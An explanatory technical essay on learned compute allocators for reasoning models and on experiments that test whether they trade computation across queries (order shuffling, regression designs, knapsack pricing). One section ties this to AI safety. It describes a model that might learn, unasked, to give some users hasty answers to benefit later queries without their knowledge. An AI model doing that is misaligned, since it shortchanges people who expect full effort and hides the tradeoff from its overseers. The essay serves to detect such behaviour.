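# Testing whether learned compute allocators optimize across queries

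## Compute allocators and the boundary between queries

A learned compute allocator is the part of an AI system that decides how much computation to use on each query. A query is a question or task that the system answers, and an evaluator scores, separately from the others. Developers build allocators because queries differ in difficulty, so a fixed allowance gives a simple sum more computation than it needs and an olympiad problem too little. "Learned" means that the allocator's rule came from training rather than from a programmer. Nobody can find such a rule by reading the source code, so it takes experiments to tell whether the allocator considers each query independently or performs cross-query optimization, which means choosing the computation for one query partly for its effect on the results of others. For example, an allocator might use less computation on one query to leave more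 for later ones. To test for this, experimenters can shuffle the queries, change only the later ones, alter whatever the queries share, or search the network's internal activations for information about later queries.

### Reasoning tokens and who decides how many

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. A reasoning model writes out its working, in what are called reasoning tokens, before it answers. The model does a roughly fixed amount of calculation per token, so a problem with many dependent steps may need more calculation than it does for one token. Writing out its working lets the model store an intermediate result, read it back, check it, and drop it if it is wrong.

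In *The Shadow Price of Reasoning*, Wan, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, under different token limits on three sets of problems and found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve. It stays near zero up to some threshold, climbs steeply past it, and then flattens. A limit that is generous for grade-school word problems can be below the threshold for a competition problem. They also sampled 50 solutions to each of a set of competition problems, sorted them by length, and found that accuracy could eventually decline as solutions got longer. That decline is weaker evidence than the S-curve because nobody assigned the lengths, and a solution may run long because the model had already gone wrong.

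A system can also use more computation by answering the same question several times and taking a majority vote. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Test-Time Compute Allocation for Reasoning LLMs via Constrained Policy Optimization*, measured accuracy at 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 samples per question. The model got some questions right on the first try, improved sharply on others with more samples, and did not improve on a third group at any budget.

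Some allocators are controllers, small predictors separate from the main model. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) reserves the term "learned controller" for a predictor or policy shaped by training, before or during deployment, and classes fixed confidence rules as heuristics. Zhai and colleagues built a classifier that uses sixteen easily computed features of a question, such as its length and whether it contains fractions, to choose the number of samples. On competition mathematics with the model DeepSeek-V3, it reached 56.2% accuracy with an average of no more than two samples per question, against 51.7% when every question got two. An oracle that knew every question's accuracy at every budget in advance reached 57.1%, so the classifier achieved most of the possible gain. The controller in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language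 Models* (2026) allocates tokens instead. It gives every query in a batch a minimum number, then distributes the rest in small portions, each to the query with the highest expected gain in accuracy.

In other systems, the reasoning model allocates its own compute by deciding when to stop thinking. Anthropic's 2025 documentation *Extended thinking* describes a scheme in which developers set a ceiling on reasoning tokens, which the model might not reach. Under the newer scheme in Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, the model decides on each request whether to think and how much, and the developer can set a general effort level. "Thinking budget" refers to both the ceiling and the amount of thinking the model chooses to use.

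This difference matters for testing because a separate controller outputs a number that an experimenter can log alongside the inputs that produced it. In a reasoning model, the allocation is just the point at which the reasoning stops, and the same weights produce the reasoning, the stopping point and the answer.

### Computation as a decision

The theory behind compute allocators is older than language models. In *Principles of Metareasoning*, Russell and Wefald (1991) treated a computation as an action with benefits and drawbacks, like any other. Metareasoning means choosing among such actions. The statistician I. J. Good had proposed a decision-theoretic treatment of reasoning about two decades earlier. In *Principles of Metalevel Control*, a thesis written under Russell, Hay asks the practical question of how long an agent should think before acting.

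The answer goes through the value of computation. Let $a_0$ be the answer the system would give now and $a_c$ the answer it would give after a further computation $c$. Then

$$\mathrm{VOC}(c) = \mathbb{E}[U(a_c)] - \mathbb{E}[U(a_0)] - \mathrm{cost}(c),$$

where $U$ is the worth of an answer. Suppose a model holds an answer with a 60% chance of being right, another thousand tokens would raise that to 75% on average, and a right answer scores 1. If the thousand tokens cost 0.05, thinking on is worth 0.10. If they cost 0.20, the model should answer now.

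*Rational Metareasoning* (Liu, 1999), a summary of a chapter from Russell and Wefald's book on the subject, lists two situations in which computing is pointless: when the time it takes outweighs the gain, and when it cannot make a difference. The second is easier to overlook. Where only the final answer counts, a check has no value if none of its possible results would change that answer, even if it is reassuring.

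Finding the best whole sequence of computations itself takes a lot of computation, so practical methods often evaluate one computation at a time, as if the system had to act immediately afterwards. This goes wrong with the S-shaped curve, because on a hard problem the next 200 tokens may be worth nothing even though the next 4,000 are worth a lot. A method that looks only 200 tokens ahead will then stop too early.

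Zabounidis, Golatkar and colleagues (2026), in *Re-FORC*, get around this by forecasting. They attach a small trained module to a frozen reasoning model, and at any point in the working it predicts the chance of a correct answer after $t$ more tokens, for a whole range of $t$. If that chance is $p$ and each token costs $\lambda$, continuing has an index of

$$g = 1 - \frac{\lambda t}{p}.$$

The system chooses the $t$ that maximizes $g$ and keeps thinking while $g$ exceeds the expected score of the best answer so far. For example, if 2,000 more tokens carry a penalty of 0.0001 each and have an even chance of success, the index is $1 - 0.2/0.5 = 0.6$, so the system should continue if its current answer is less than 60% likely to be right. On four mathematics benchmarks, this kind of stopping used up to 26% less computation than fixed cutoffs at the same accuracy.

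Re-FORC may forecast thousands of tokens ahead, but only within the current query. This is good metareasoning, and a test for cross-query optimization should not count it as a positive. The tests are meant to detect an allocator whose forecasts, explicit or not, extend into the next query.

### One query or the whole sequence

The difference is easiest to see in the objectives. For query $i$, with $t_i$ tokens spent and a score of $R_i$, the per-query objective is

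$$J_i = \mathbb{E}[R_i(t_i)] - \lambda t_i,$$

the expected score minus the cost of the tokens. Zabounidis and colleagues use an objective of this form. For a sequence of $n$ queries one can instead write

$$J_{\text{sum}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i(t_i, s_i)\Big], \qquad s_{i+1} = f(s_i, q_i, t_i).$$

Here $q_i$ is the query and $s_i$ is the shared state, meaning anything left over from processing one query that can affect a later one. The simplest case is a remaining budget, where $s_{i+1} = s_i - t_i$ and no query can use more than is left. Commercial systems already have such budgets. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes a feature that shows the model a running countdown of the tokens left for a long piece of work and lets developers carry the remainder over from one request to the next. The conversation so far and a memory file are also shared state.

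Now ask what one more token on query $i$ does to the sum. Treating tokens as continuous,

$$\frac{dJ_{\text{sum}}}{dt_i} = \frac{\partial\, \mathbb{E}[R_i]}{\partial t_i} + \sum_{j>i} \frac{d\,\mathbb{E}[R_j]}{dt_i}.$$

The per-query objective has the same first term, but it replaces the sum over later queries with a constant penalty, $-\lambda$. An allocator that optimizes across queries takes that sum into account. With a shared budget, the later terms are usually negative, because tokens used now are unavailable later. With a memory file, they can be positive, because a result that the model works out at length and writes down on query 3 may save work on query 7. Such an allocator might therefore use more tokens on an early query than that query alone justifies, because the notes could help with later ones.

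In these tests, an allocator is myopic if the compute it uses on the current query does not depend on predictions about later ones. It may still depend on the remaining budget or on what earlier queries left in the context. Metareasoning and AI safety use the word differently, which causes confusion. In metareasoning, a myopic method looks only one computation ahead, so Re-FORC is not myopic in that sense, although it is in the sense used here. In AI safety, the term usually describes a model that optimizes only for results within the current training episode. An episode may well contain forty queries, so a model that is myopic in this sense can still make tradeoffs among them.

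Some allocators explicitly trade compute between queries. CLEAR, the method of Wan and colleagues, takes a batch of queries with one token budget and solves for the split that maximizes total expected utility. Zhai and colleagues also start from a shared budget, but a common penalty on computation then lets their classifier handle each query separately. The survey describes Strategic Scaling, which distributes samples across queries under a shared budget using an online bandit, an algorithm that learns from results as they arrive. CLEAR's objective is a sum over queries, so we can tell without an experiment that it weighs them against one another. This is harder to determine for an allocator that receives queries one at a time and whose rule is stored in trained weights.

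### Why anyone tests for it

The main motive comes from AI safety. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) proposed a system called Scientist AI as an alternative to AI agents that pursue goals in the world. It has a world model, which generates causal theories to explain observations, and an inference machine, which takes a question and returns the probability of an answer. The inference machine should have no goals of its own, and part of the argument for this depends on the boundary between queries. They argue that a system needs a persistent state to pursue a goal, because it has to keep track of which goal it has. Their design therefore sends each query to a fresh instance, gives identical results for identical queries, and carries no memory over between calls.

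The same proposal allows the inference machine to think for a variable time, generating explanations and arguments that sharpen its probabilities. Some component then has to decide how long it thinks. If that component tracks a budget that earlier queries have drawn from, the answer to a query also depends on how much compute those queries used, so the budget reintroduces shared state.

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) proves a bound on the probability that training yields a dangerous predictor. It considers harms that a single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause. To cause such a harm, a predictor would typically have to underestimate danger on many queries in mutually consistent ways. The bound is the product of two quantities, the largest share of dangerous predictors at any given level of training loss before training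 has any influence, and the factor by which training could raise that share. Bengio and colleagues argue that the share is tiny because such coordination is rare, and that the factor stays small because training never rewards a prediction for its consequences. LawZero, the nonprofit behind the work, also says in its announcement, *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), that serious harm would require coordinated, sustained dishonesty across many separate answers.

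An allocator that gives query 12 a poor answer so that queries 13 to 20 get better ones is coordinating across answers in a small way. This is very far from a hidden plan. The answer to query 12 is hasty but probably honest, and the allocator may have learned only to save tokens. Thinking budgets are still a convenient place to test whether training produces coordination that nobody asked for, because tokens are easy to count and an experimenter can run the same query hundreds of times with different neighbouring queries.

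Many users would not mind this. Someone who gives an agent twenty tasks and a fixed allowance wants it to spend little on the hopeless ones, and a system that treated every query as if it were the only one would do worse by that user's own standards. Anthropic offers the countdown so that the model can prioritize. CLEAR gives no tokens to queries whose likely benefit doesn't justify the compute, which Wan and colleagues call "rational abandonment". When tokens were scarce, it reached up to three times the overall accuracy of an equal split.

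Whether a positive test reveals a fault depends on what the allocator was supposed to do. If twenty tasks belong to one person who cares about the total, trading compute between them helps that person. If they belong to twenty people who each expect a full effort, the trade gives some of them worse answers to benefit others. It also matters whether the trade happens in explicit code or inside a learned model. Bengio and colleagues, in the 2026 design, let the code around the predictor take consequences into account, provided it uses explicit criteria that people can audit. CLEAR's abandonment rule is at least explicit, so anyone can read it in the published algorithm and object to it. If a reasoning model had learned the same rule, its users would see only that some answers were faster and worse.

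## What a forward-looking allocator does differently

An allocator can achieve the best total score over a sequence without considering later queries at each decision. Given the right penalty per token in advance, it can handle each query separately and still split the budget as well as possible. A good total is therefore weak evidence of cross-query optimization. Better evidence comes from changing the other queries and measuring whether the allocator gives a given query a different number of tokens.

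### One price for every query

Dividing a fixed budget among queries is a version of the knapsack problem, in which a packer with a weight limit looks for the most valuable set of items. Here computation is the weight and the chance of a correct answer is the value. Let $p_i(t_i)$ be the chance that the system answers query $i$ correctly with $t_i$ tokens, and let $B$ be the budget. The problem is

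$$\max_{t_1,\dots,t_n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i(t_i) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{n} t_i \le B.$$

The budget constraint ties the queries together. The standard trick is to charge for tokens instead of rationing them. With a price $\lambda \ge 0$ per token, the Lagrangian is

$$L(t,\lambda) = \sum_i p_i(t_i) - \lambda\Big(\sum_i t_i - B\Big) = \sum_i \big[p_i(t_i) - \lambda t_i\big] + \lambda B.$$

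The term $\lambda B$ is the same for every allocation, and each bracket is the per-query objective $J_i$ from earlier, which involves only one query. An allocator can therefore maximize the whole sum by maximizing each $J_i$ separately.

Suppose these separate choices, $t_i^*$, add up to exactly $B$. Then no other allocation $t$ within the budget does better, because

$$\sum_i p_i(t_i) \;\le\; L(t,\lambda) \;\le\; L(t^*,\lambda) \;=\; \sum_i p_i(t_i^*).$$

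The first step holds because an allocation within the budget makes the term $-\lambda(\sum_i t_i - B)$ zero or positive. The second holds because $t^*$ maximizes $L$, and the last because $t^*$ uses the whole budget. Economists call this $\lambda$ the shadow price, which is roughly how much one more token of budget would add to the total.

This argument doesn't require smooth curves. *Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Method for Solving Problems of Optimum Allocation of Resources*, a paper from operations research, notes that the method works for arbitrary functions and that any solution it finds is a true one, but it may find none. For example, a query might have a 10% chance of success at 2 units of computation and a 90% chance at 4, the steep part of an S-curve, when the budget is only 2 units. An allocator would choose 4 units at a price below 0.225 per unit and none at a higher price.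 No price would make it choose 2. For yes-or-no choices, *A Note on the Generalized Lagrange Multiplier Solution* gives the exact condition: a price can produce an optimal solution only if that solution is an extreme point, or corner, of the region that the linear constraints enclose.

### Setting the price before deployment or at run time

Zhai and colleagues fixed the penalty per sample before deployment. For each combination of model and benchmark, they measured accuracy on 200 questions at every sample count and searched for the penalty at which the average number of samples per question met a target. For DeepSeek-V3 on competition mathematics, a penalty of 0.057 gave an average of about 1.5 samples, and 0.008 gave about 3. They labelled each question with its best sample count at the chosen penalty and trained the classifier to predict these labels from the questions' features.

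Once deployed, the classifier receives one question at a time and no information about the remaining budget. The penalty on each sample isn't an input either. It affects only the labels used to train the classifier, so a new budget requires new labels. The system still shifts samples between questions, and the overall allocation is good, even though it never compares two questions at run time. With a target of two samples per question, the labels gave 77% of the competition problems one sample and 7% of them eight or more.

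Zhai and colleagues state that this price solves the budget problem exactly. That is too strong when samples come in whole numbers, because the average number of samples then rises in steps as the price falls. For the model Qwen2.5-7B, the search ended at an average of 2.835 samples per question against a target of 3. Zhai and colleagues close such gaps by randomly mixing the labels from two neighbouring prices. In principle only one question needs a mixed allocation, so the loss over 200 questions is negligible.

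A fixed-price allocator uses tokens on a query until the expected gain per token falls below a constant price. On their grade-school problems, with a target of two samples per question, the search set this price to zero, because even at that price the best allocation averaged only 1.77 samples. The allocator then behaves just like a greedy one, which uses whatever tokens help the current query. Experimenters therefore need a budget tight enough to force a choice between queries.

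CLEAR, the method of Wan and colleagues, computes its price at run time from the queries actually in the batch. A small predictor estimates the threshold $\tau_i$ at which more tokens start to help query $i$. Past that threshold, CLEAR assumes a utility of

$$\phi_i(t) = \alpha (t-\tau_i)\, e^{-\beta(t-\tau_i)},$$

which rises quickly and later declines. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the same for the whole batch. At the best allocation, the slope of this curve equals the price, which gives

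$$t_i^*(\lambda) = \tau_i + \frac{1}{\beta}\Big[1 - W_0\Big(\frac{\lambda e}{\alpha}\Big)\Big],$$

where $W_0$ is the Lambert W function, the inverse of $we^w$. The formula applies only to queries that CLEAR doesn't abandon. To find the price, it adds up the demand at a trial price, raises the price if demand exceeds the budget and lowers it otherwise, and repeats until the two match. Its advantage over an equal split disappears when tokens are plentiful. With an average of 2,048 tokens per query on a mostly easy set of problems, both reached 49.0% accuracy.

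In CLEAR, the other queries affect a given query only through the price and $\beta$, which the algorithm computes for the whole batch. Replacing the other queries with much harder ones changes both numbers, and so changes the query's allocation. The same replacement has no effect on the classifier of Zhai and colleagues. Wan and colleagues tested streams of 500 queries, where replacing a single query would hardly move the price, so an experiment on short sequences has a better chance of detecting a response.

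The controller in *Predictive Scheduling for Efficient Inference-Time Reasoning in Large Language Models* also has access to the whole batch. It doesn't compute a price, but the expected gain from the last portion of tokens it allocates plays the same role.

### Three queries and ten units

For example, suppose an allocator has 10 units of computation for three queries. Query A has a 0.5 chance of success with 4 units and 0.6 with 8. Query B has a 0.9 chance with 4 units, and query C has a 0.9 chance with 2. The chance is zero with fewer than 4 units for A or B, or fewer than 2 for C.

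In the order A, B, C, a greedy allocator uses 8 units on A because that maximizes the chance of answering A correctly. The 2 units left are too few for B, so they go to C. The expected number of correct answers is $0.6 + 0 + 0.9 = 1.5$. A forward-looking allocator, which decides how much to use on the current query based on what it expects of later ones, gives A only 4 units. That leaves enough for both B and C, for an expected $0.5 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.3$ correct answers. Moving 4 units from A to B loses 0.1 expected correct answers on A and gains 0.9 on B.

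If the order is reversed to C, B, A, the greedy allocator spends 2 units on C and 4 on B, which leaves 4 for A, and its expected result is also 2.3. In this example, order affects only the allocator that ignores later queries. Greedy behaviour is a realistic possibility, since *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) reports that reasoning models sharing one budget across questions behave largely this way.

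A fixed-price allocator also has an expected total of 2.3, in either order. The first 4 units on A gain 0.125 each and the next 4 gain 0.025 each. Each unit gains 0.225 on B and 0.45 on C. At any price between 0.025 and 0.125, the allocator decides each query separately and gives 4 units to A, 4 to B and 2 to C, which uses the whole budget. Neither the total nor the order of the queries can distinguish this allocator from the forward-looking one.

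Changing the circumstances can distinguish these allocators. The table shows how much each spends on A, the first query. It also includes a pacing allocator, which limits spending based on the remaining budget, regardless of the later queries. Here it spends at most half of what remains on any query. In one variation, B and C become unsolvable, and the allocator has this information before it starts on A. In the other, B and C are unchanged and the budget doubles to 20.

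| Allocator | Baseline | B and C unsolvable | Budget doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Fixed-price | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Pacing | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Forward-looking | 4 | 8 | 8 |

When B and C become unsolvable, the units have no other use, so the forward-looking allocator gives A 8, the most it can use. The pacing allocator can still give A at most 5 units, and the fifth doesn't help. When the budget instead doubles to 20 units, the pacing allocator's limit rises to 10, and both allocators give A 8. The forward-looking allocator does so because all three queries together need only 14 units.

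Each row is different, but the experimenter needs both variations to see this. The fixed-price and pacing allocators would look identical if the experimenter only made B and C unsolvable, and doubling the budget alone would not separate the pacing allocator from the forward-looking one. The greedy and fixed-price allocators respond to neither change and differ only in how many units they use, so the experimenter also has to know that A benefits from more than 4 units. With a real model, this requires running A alone at several budgets beforehand.

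The pacing allocator makes the best first choice at baseline and then does badly. After spending 4 units on A, it has 6 left and a limit of 3, which is too few for B. It gives C 2 units and ends with an expected 1.4, below even the greedy allocator. Saving units on the first query doesn't ensure that they are used well later.

### A reserve learned as a habit

Suppose a developer uses shared-budget training on thousands of short sequences like this one, each with a hard query followed by easier ones. In shared-budget training, the queries in a sequence draw on one budget and their scores add up to a single reward. Early in training, the model sometimes uses 8 units on the first query and loses the second query's score. Training discourages this, and eventually the model stops at 4 units on the first query.

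The trained model may stop at 4 without predicting anything about B or C. It has learned when to stop on queries of this kind, and it would do the same if A were the only query. In the table it would fall in the fixed-price row. The training process optimized across queries, and the model applies the result. This is easy to check for the classifier of Zhai and colleagues, whose code searches for a price during training but not at run time.

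"Does the allocator optimize across queries?" can mean either whether training shaped the rule by trading some queries against others, or whether the trained system makes such trades itself. An experiment on the finished model can answer only the second question. Answering the first requires the training objective and data, because a model trained on single queries with a per-token penalty could learn exactly the same stopping rule as one trained to trade queries against each other.

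Psychologists developed an experiment for a similar problem in animals. In the version that *Predictive representations* (2024) describes, a rat learns to press a lever for food. The experimenter then lets it eat until it is full and measures whether it keeps pressing when no food arrives. Goal-directed pressing should stop because the food has lost its value, while habitual pressing should continue. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) outlines a version for AI agents. Experimenters would train one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then make the reward worthless, either by setting it to zero in a separate phase without telling the agent or by telling the agent that the reward no longer has value.

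For a compute allocator, holding compute in reserve corresponds to pressing the lever, and the scores on later queries correspond to the food. Making B and C unsolvable removes the reason to hold compute back. If the allocator still stops at 4 units on A, the reserve doesn't depend on the scores available on later queries.

Either result can be misread. A forward-looking allocator will also stay at 4 if it fails to recognize that B and C are unsolvable, so the experimenter should check separately that it recognizes this, for instance by asking the model to rate its chances on each. An increase to 8 could come from habit if the training sequences included some with hopeless later queries, since the model may have learned to spend freely whenever the rest looks hopeless. Habit is a weaker explanation for an increase that follows a change that never came up in training, so the experimenter could,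 for example, announce that B and C no longer count towards the score.

I don't expect a sharp line between a rule and a plan. A rule that responds correctly to enough different changes serves the same function as a plan, regardless of how it was produced.

### When later queries have not arrived

In the example, the allocator could inspect B and C before starting on A. Most services handle queries as they arrive, so an allocator has to compare the current query with what the budget would probably earn later. Let $V(b)$ be the expected total score from all later queries with budget $b$. With $B_t$ units left, the best amount to spend now is the $t$ that maximizes

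$$p(t) + V(B_t - t).$$

The opportunity cost of spending $t$ is the drop in later value, $V(B_t) - V(B_t - t)$. In the example, B and C together need 6 units and are worth 1.8, so spending 4 of the 10 units on A doesn't reduce later value. Spending 8 leaves only enough for C, which reduces later value by 0.9 for a gain of 0.1 on A.

*CoordRoute* (Huangfu, Du and Chen, 2026) applies this formula to routing, which means choosing which of several language models should answer a request. All requests in a five-minute window share a compute budget. To estimate $V$, the router takes the latest 128 requests and works out the best average score they could have reached at each average budget. It then multiplies that score by the number of requests it expects in the rest of the window, including those already waiting. The router doesn't predict any particular request, but it is still forward-looking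 because its current choice depends on an estimate of what is to come.

A price fixed in advance fails when conditions differ from those it was set for. Huangfu and colleagues took an existing router that uses a fixed trade-off between quality and cost, and tuned it for 100 requests per window. When 200 arrived, 41.7% of them got no complete answer. When only 50 arrived, 57.6% of the budget went unused. When they fixed the price in their own router and changed nothing else, it completed 74.8% of requests instead of 91.9%.

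The difference also appears in individual choices. The queue-aware router sent 57.0% of requests to the strongest model when nothing was waiting and 30.3% when more than ten requests were. The router with the fixed trade-off sent 45.7% and 45.0% under the same conditions. A pacing rule that responds to a depleted budget could produce a similar shift, because a long queue may coincide with a depleted budget. If the router's design were unknown, this comparison would therefore leave some doubt, but the published algorithm shows that it counts the waiting requests directly.

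Many online systems use pacing instead. Lee and Wong (2026), in *Drift-Aware LLM Routing with Sparse Contexts and Shared Budgets*, adjust the price after every request:

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_t + \eta\,(c_t - b)\big),$$

where $c_t$ is a cautious estimate of what request $t$ used, $b$ is the allowance per request and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment. Overspending makes computation dearer for the next request. This is a carryover effect, an effect of earlier queries on how the system handles a later one. The formula contains nothing about requests still to come, so it can't produce an anticipation effect, in which later queries influence the current one while the past stays fixed. Lee and Wong accordingly measure their router against a paced ideal. They point out that a fully anticipatory policy could overspend deliberately in one period and compensate in another, which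 would require assumptions about how to predict the change.

Pacing can come very close to the best possible result. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) studies an employer who interviews $n$ candidates one at a time, may hire $k$ of them, and must decide on each immediately. The employer knows how ability is distributed but not who will come next. If the employer fixes the chance of hiring each type of candidate in advance, the positions tend to fill too early, and the expected loss compared with choosing after seeing everyone generally grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$. If the employer instead adjusts the hiring standard according to the ratio of open positions to remaining candidates, the expected loss stays below a constant, however many candidates there are.

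That rule needs only two running numbers and a distribution known beforehand. An allocator that worked the same way would achieve nearly the best total without predicting any particular later query. In the routing experiments of Huangfu and colleagues, lookahead beat pacing at all 21 budgets, but the smallest margin, against tuned pacing, was only 3.15%.

*Pathwise-Budgeted LLM Routing* (Qin, Yu et al., 2026) compares totals and decisions more directly. Its router adjusts its price according to recent spending and the budget left per remaining task. In eight simulated settings simple enough to compute the optimal policy exactly, the router solved 92% to 98% as many tasks as that policy but chose an optimal action in only 31% to 64% of its decisions. An experimenter who looked only at the totals could easily have mistaken it for a near-perfect planner.

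In another constructed case, the best first choice depends on the number of remaining tasks in a way that simple pacing can't reproduce. The budget is 7.5 units, and a reliable model uses 4 units and succeeds 75% of the time. A risky model always succeeds and usually uses 1 unit, but one time in five it uses 9, which ends service for all later tasks. With one or two tasks left, the router should start with the risky model, because there is little later work to lose. With three to six left, it should start with the reliable one. For five tasks, this raises the expected number solved from 3.36 to 3.70. With seven or more, the risky model is best again, because the 4 units for one reliable call could cover several 1-unit calls to the risky model.

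As the number of tasks grows, the budget per task falls, so the initial price in Qin and colleagues' router rises. Adding tasks can therefore switch the router from the risky model to the reliable one, but never back. If adding tasks made an allocator of unknown design switch in both directions, a rule of this kind could not explain its behavior.

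## Shuffling the order of queries

The easiest way to test an allocator is to give it the same queries in different orders, which takes many runs but no new queries or access to the weights. If a query receives 3,000 tokens in one order and 800 in another, and repeated runs confirm the gap, its share depends on the order. It is much harder to tell whether the allocation reflects a prediction about later queries, because moving a query from before the current one to after it changes both which queries came earlier and which are still to come.

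### From shuffled runs to a regression

The experimenter starts with $n$ queries and one budget, and runs each query alone several times to learn how many tokens it normally takes and how often the system gets it right. Twenty queries have about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ possible orders, so the experimenter can test only a sample. Random orders work if there are enough of them, but a balanced design needs fewer. In a Latin square, $n$ orders put every query in every position exactly once. A Williams design, which medical researchers use when each patient receives several treatments in turn, also makes each query directly follow every other one equally often.

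The experimenter runs each order several times, since sampling makes token counts vary even when the input is identical, and records $t_{ik}$, the tokens that query $i$ received in run $k$. A regression then splits these counts into parts:

$$t_{ik} = \alpha_i + \beta_{p(i,k)} + \gamma P_{ik} + \delta F_{ik} + \varepsilon_{ik}.$$

Here $\alpha_i$ is the number of tokens query $i$ usually takes, $\beta_p$ is the effect of being in position $p$, and $\varepsilon_{ik}$ is noise. $P_{ik}$ summarizes the queries that came before query $i$ in run $k$, for instance as the total number of tokens they take when run alone. $F_{ik}$ does the same for the queries that came after it.

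Only $\delta$ measures anticipation. A position effect can come from a depleted budget or from a long context that the model handles badly. The coefficient $\gamma$ captures carryover from particular queries, since a predecessor that used many tokens leaves less budget and a related one may leave a useful result in the context. The queries in $F_{ik}$ have not used any tokens yet, so they can affect query $i$ only through the allocator's information or predictions about them. An allocator that saves tokens for later queries that need many would have a negative $\delta$.

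Unfortunately, shuffling one fixed set is not enough to estimate $\delta$. Let $x_j$ be the tokens that query $j$ takes alone and $X$ the total for the set. Then

$$P_{ik} + F_{ik} = X - x_i,$$

which is the same in every order. Substituting for $F_{ik}$ gives

$$\gamma P_{ik} + \delta F_{ik} = (\gamma - \delta) P_{ik} + \delta (X - x_i).$$

The last part is constant for each query, so $\alpha_i$ absorbs it, and the data determine only the difference $\gamma - \delta$. Using averages instead of sums doesn't solve this, because for a given query and position, the average of the preceding queries determines the average of the following ones.

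The remedy is to use many sets that share some queries. If a query's companions need a lot of compute in one set and little in another, $X$ varies, and the compute used before and after the query can vary independently. The regression should also include the budget that remains when the query starts, since much of the carryover acts through it. Runs in which a query comes first are especially useful because nothing precedes it and the budget is full. If the number of tokens it gets in those runs depends on which companions follow, the allocator is anticipating them.

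A system that receives queries one at a time, drawn at random from a large pool, also provides a check on the analysis. It has no information about which queries are still to come, so if its estimate of $\delta$ is well away from zero, there is probably a mistake in the analysis.

### Order effects without foresight

A greedy allocator shows strong order effects as soon as its budget runs short. In the earlier example with 10 units of computation, it uses 4 units on query B, 2 on C, and either 8 on A if that many remain or 4 if not. Averaged over all six orders, the first query gets 4.7 units, the second 3.3 and the last 2.0. This decline comes entirely from the budget running out, since the allocator has no rule about position. The fixed-price and forward-looking allocators use 4 units on A, 4 on B and 2 on C in every order, so they average 3.3 units at each position.

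The same six runs also contain a false sign of anticipation. A receives 8 units in the three orders where B comes later and 4 units in the three where B comes earlier. This happens because B has already used 4 units when it comes before A, but an experimenter might conclude that the allocator spends more on A because B is still to come. Testing for anticipation would require comparing runs where B comes earlier with runs where B comes later, with the same budget left for A. These six orders don't allow that comparison, however many times they are repeated, because A starts with 8 or 10 units when B comes later and with 4 or 6 when B comes earlier.

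### Mathematics exams with one token budget

In *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues gave reasoning models mathematics exams with a single token budget for each exam. They built 50 exams at each of three lengths (5, 10 and 20 questions), using problems rated 5 or lower for difficulty from Omni-MATH, a collection of olympiad-level problems. Five of the seven models have downloadable weights: two that DeepSeek distilled from its R1 model, with 7 and 14 billion parameters, and three Qwen3 models, with 8, 14 and 32 billion. The other two were DeepSeek-V4 Flash and Pro.

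The prompt included every question with its point value, the budget, and the goal of maximizing the total score, but not the difficulty ratings. Each model produced one stretch of reasoning, with no required structure, and then gave its final answers in a separate turn that did not count against the budget.

The same exams appeared under four scoring schemes. In the fixed scheme, every question was worth 10 points, and in the random scheme, each was worth between 1 and 15 points regardless of difficulty. The aligned scheme gave harder questions more points, and the reversed scheme gave easier questions more. The questions also came in three orders: random, easy first and hard first.

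The reasoning was one continuous text, so the experimenters searched it for the labels Q1, Q2 and so on, and assigned the tokens between two labels to the earlier one. This is approximate, because if a model mentions Q3 while working on Q7, the text after the mention counts towards Q3 until the next label. A question counted as seriously attempted if it received at least 200 tokens or came up in at least two separate segments.

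To find the order in which a model worked, they computed a centre for each attempted question,

$$c_i = \frac{\sum_s \tau_s p_s}{\sum_s \tau_s},$$

where $\tau_s$ is the length of a segment and $p_s$ is where it starts. A question with 100 tokens at the very beginning and 900 tokens starting at token 5,000 has its centre at 4,500. The weighting matters because some models run through all the questions before they start work, and an order based on first mentions would make them look more sequential than they are.

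Even with random orders, hard questions may happen to cluster near the start of some exams. Fan and colleagues therefore used a partial Spearman correlation, which compares rankings while controlling for a third variable. For effort $t$ and position $\pi$, controlling for difficulty $d$, it is

$$\rho_{t,\pi\mid d} = \frac{\rho_{t,\pi} - \rho_{t,d}\,\rho_{\pi,d}}{\sqrt{(1-\rho_{t,d}^2)(1-\rho_{\pi,d}^2)}}.$$

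For example, suppose effort has a plain correlation of $-0.40$ with position and $0.3$ with difficulty, and harder questions tend to come early (a correlation of $-0.2$ between difficulty and position). The partial correlation between effort and position, controlling for difficulty, is then $-0.36$, so difficulty accounted for a small part of the apparent position effect. The table gives the measured averages over all seven models. The rows for position and difficulty use partial correlations under fixed scoring, and the rows for point value use plain correlations under random scoring.

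| Correlation | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort and position | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Effort and difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Effort and point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Solving order and position | 0.68 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| Solving order and point value | −0.03 | −0.09 | −0.07 |

Models mostly worked through the exam from top to bottom and gave later questions less effort, more so in longer exams. Point values had little effect on the order or the effort. The correlation between solving order and position in the exam was about 0.9 for the two distilled models and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, but only 0.40 for the largest Qwen3 model.

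The position effect probably grows in large part because the models run out of tokens. In exams with 20 questions, the open models gave no tokens to 51% of the questions, and DeepSeek-V4 Flash gave none to 69%. A greedy allocator would leave questions without tokens in the same way. The correlation with difficulty also fits this explanation. A hard question takes more tokens once a model has started on it, but difficulty has less effect on token use when the model never reaches most of the exam.

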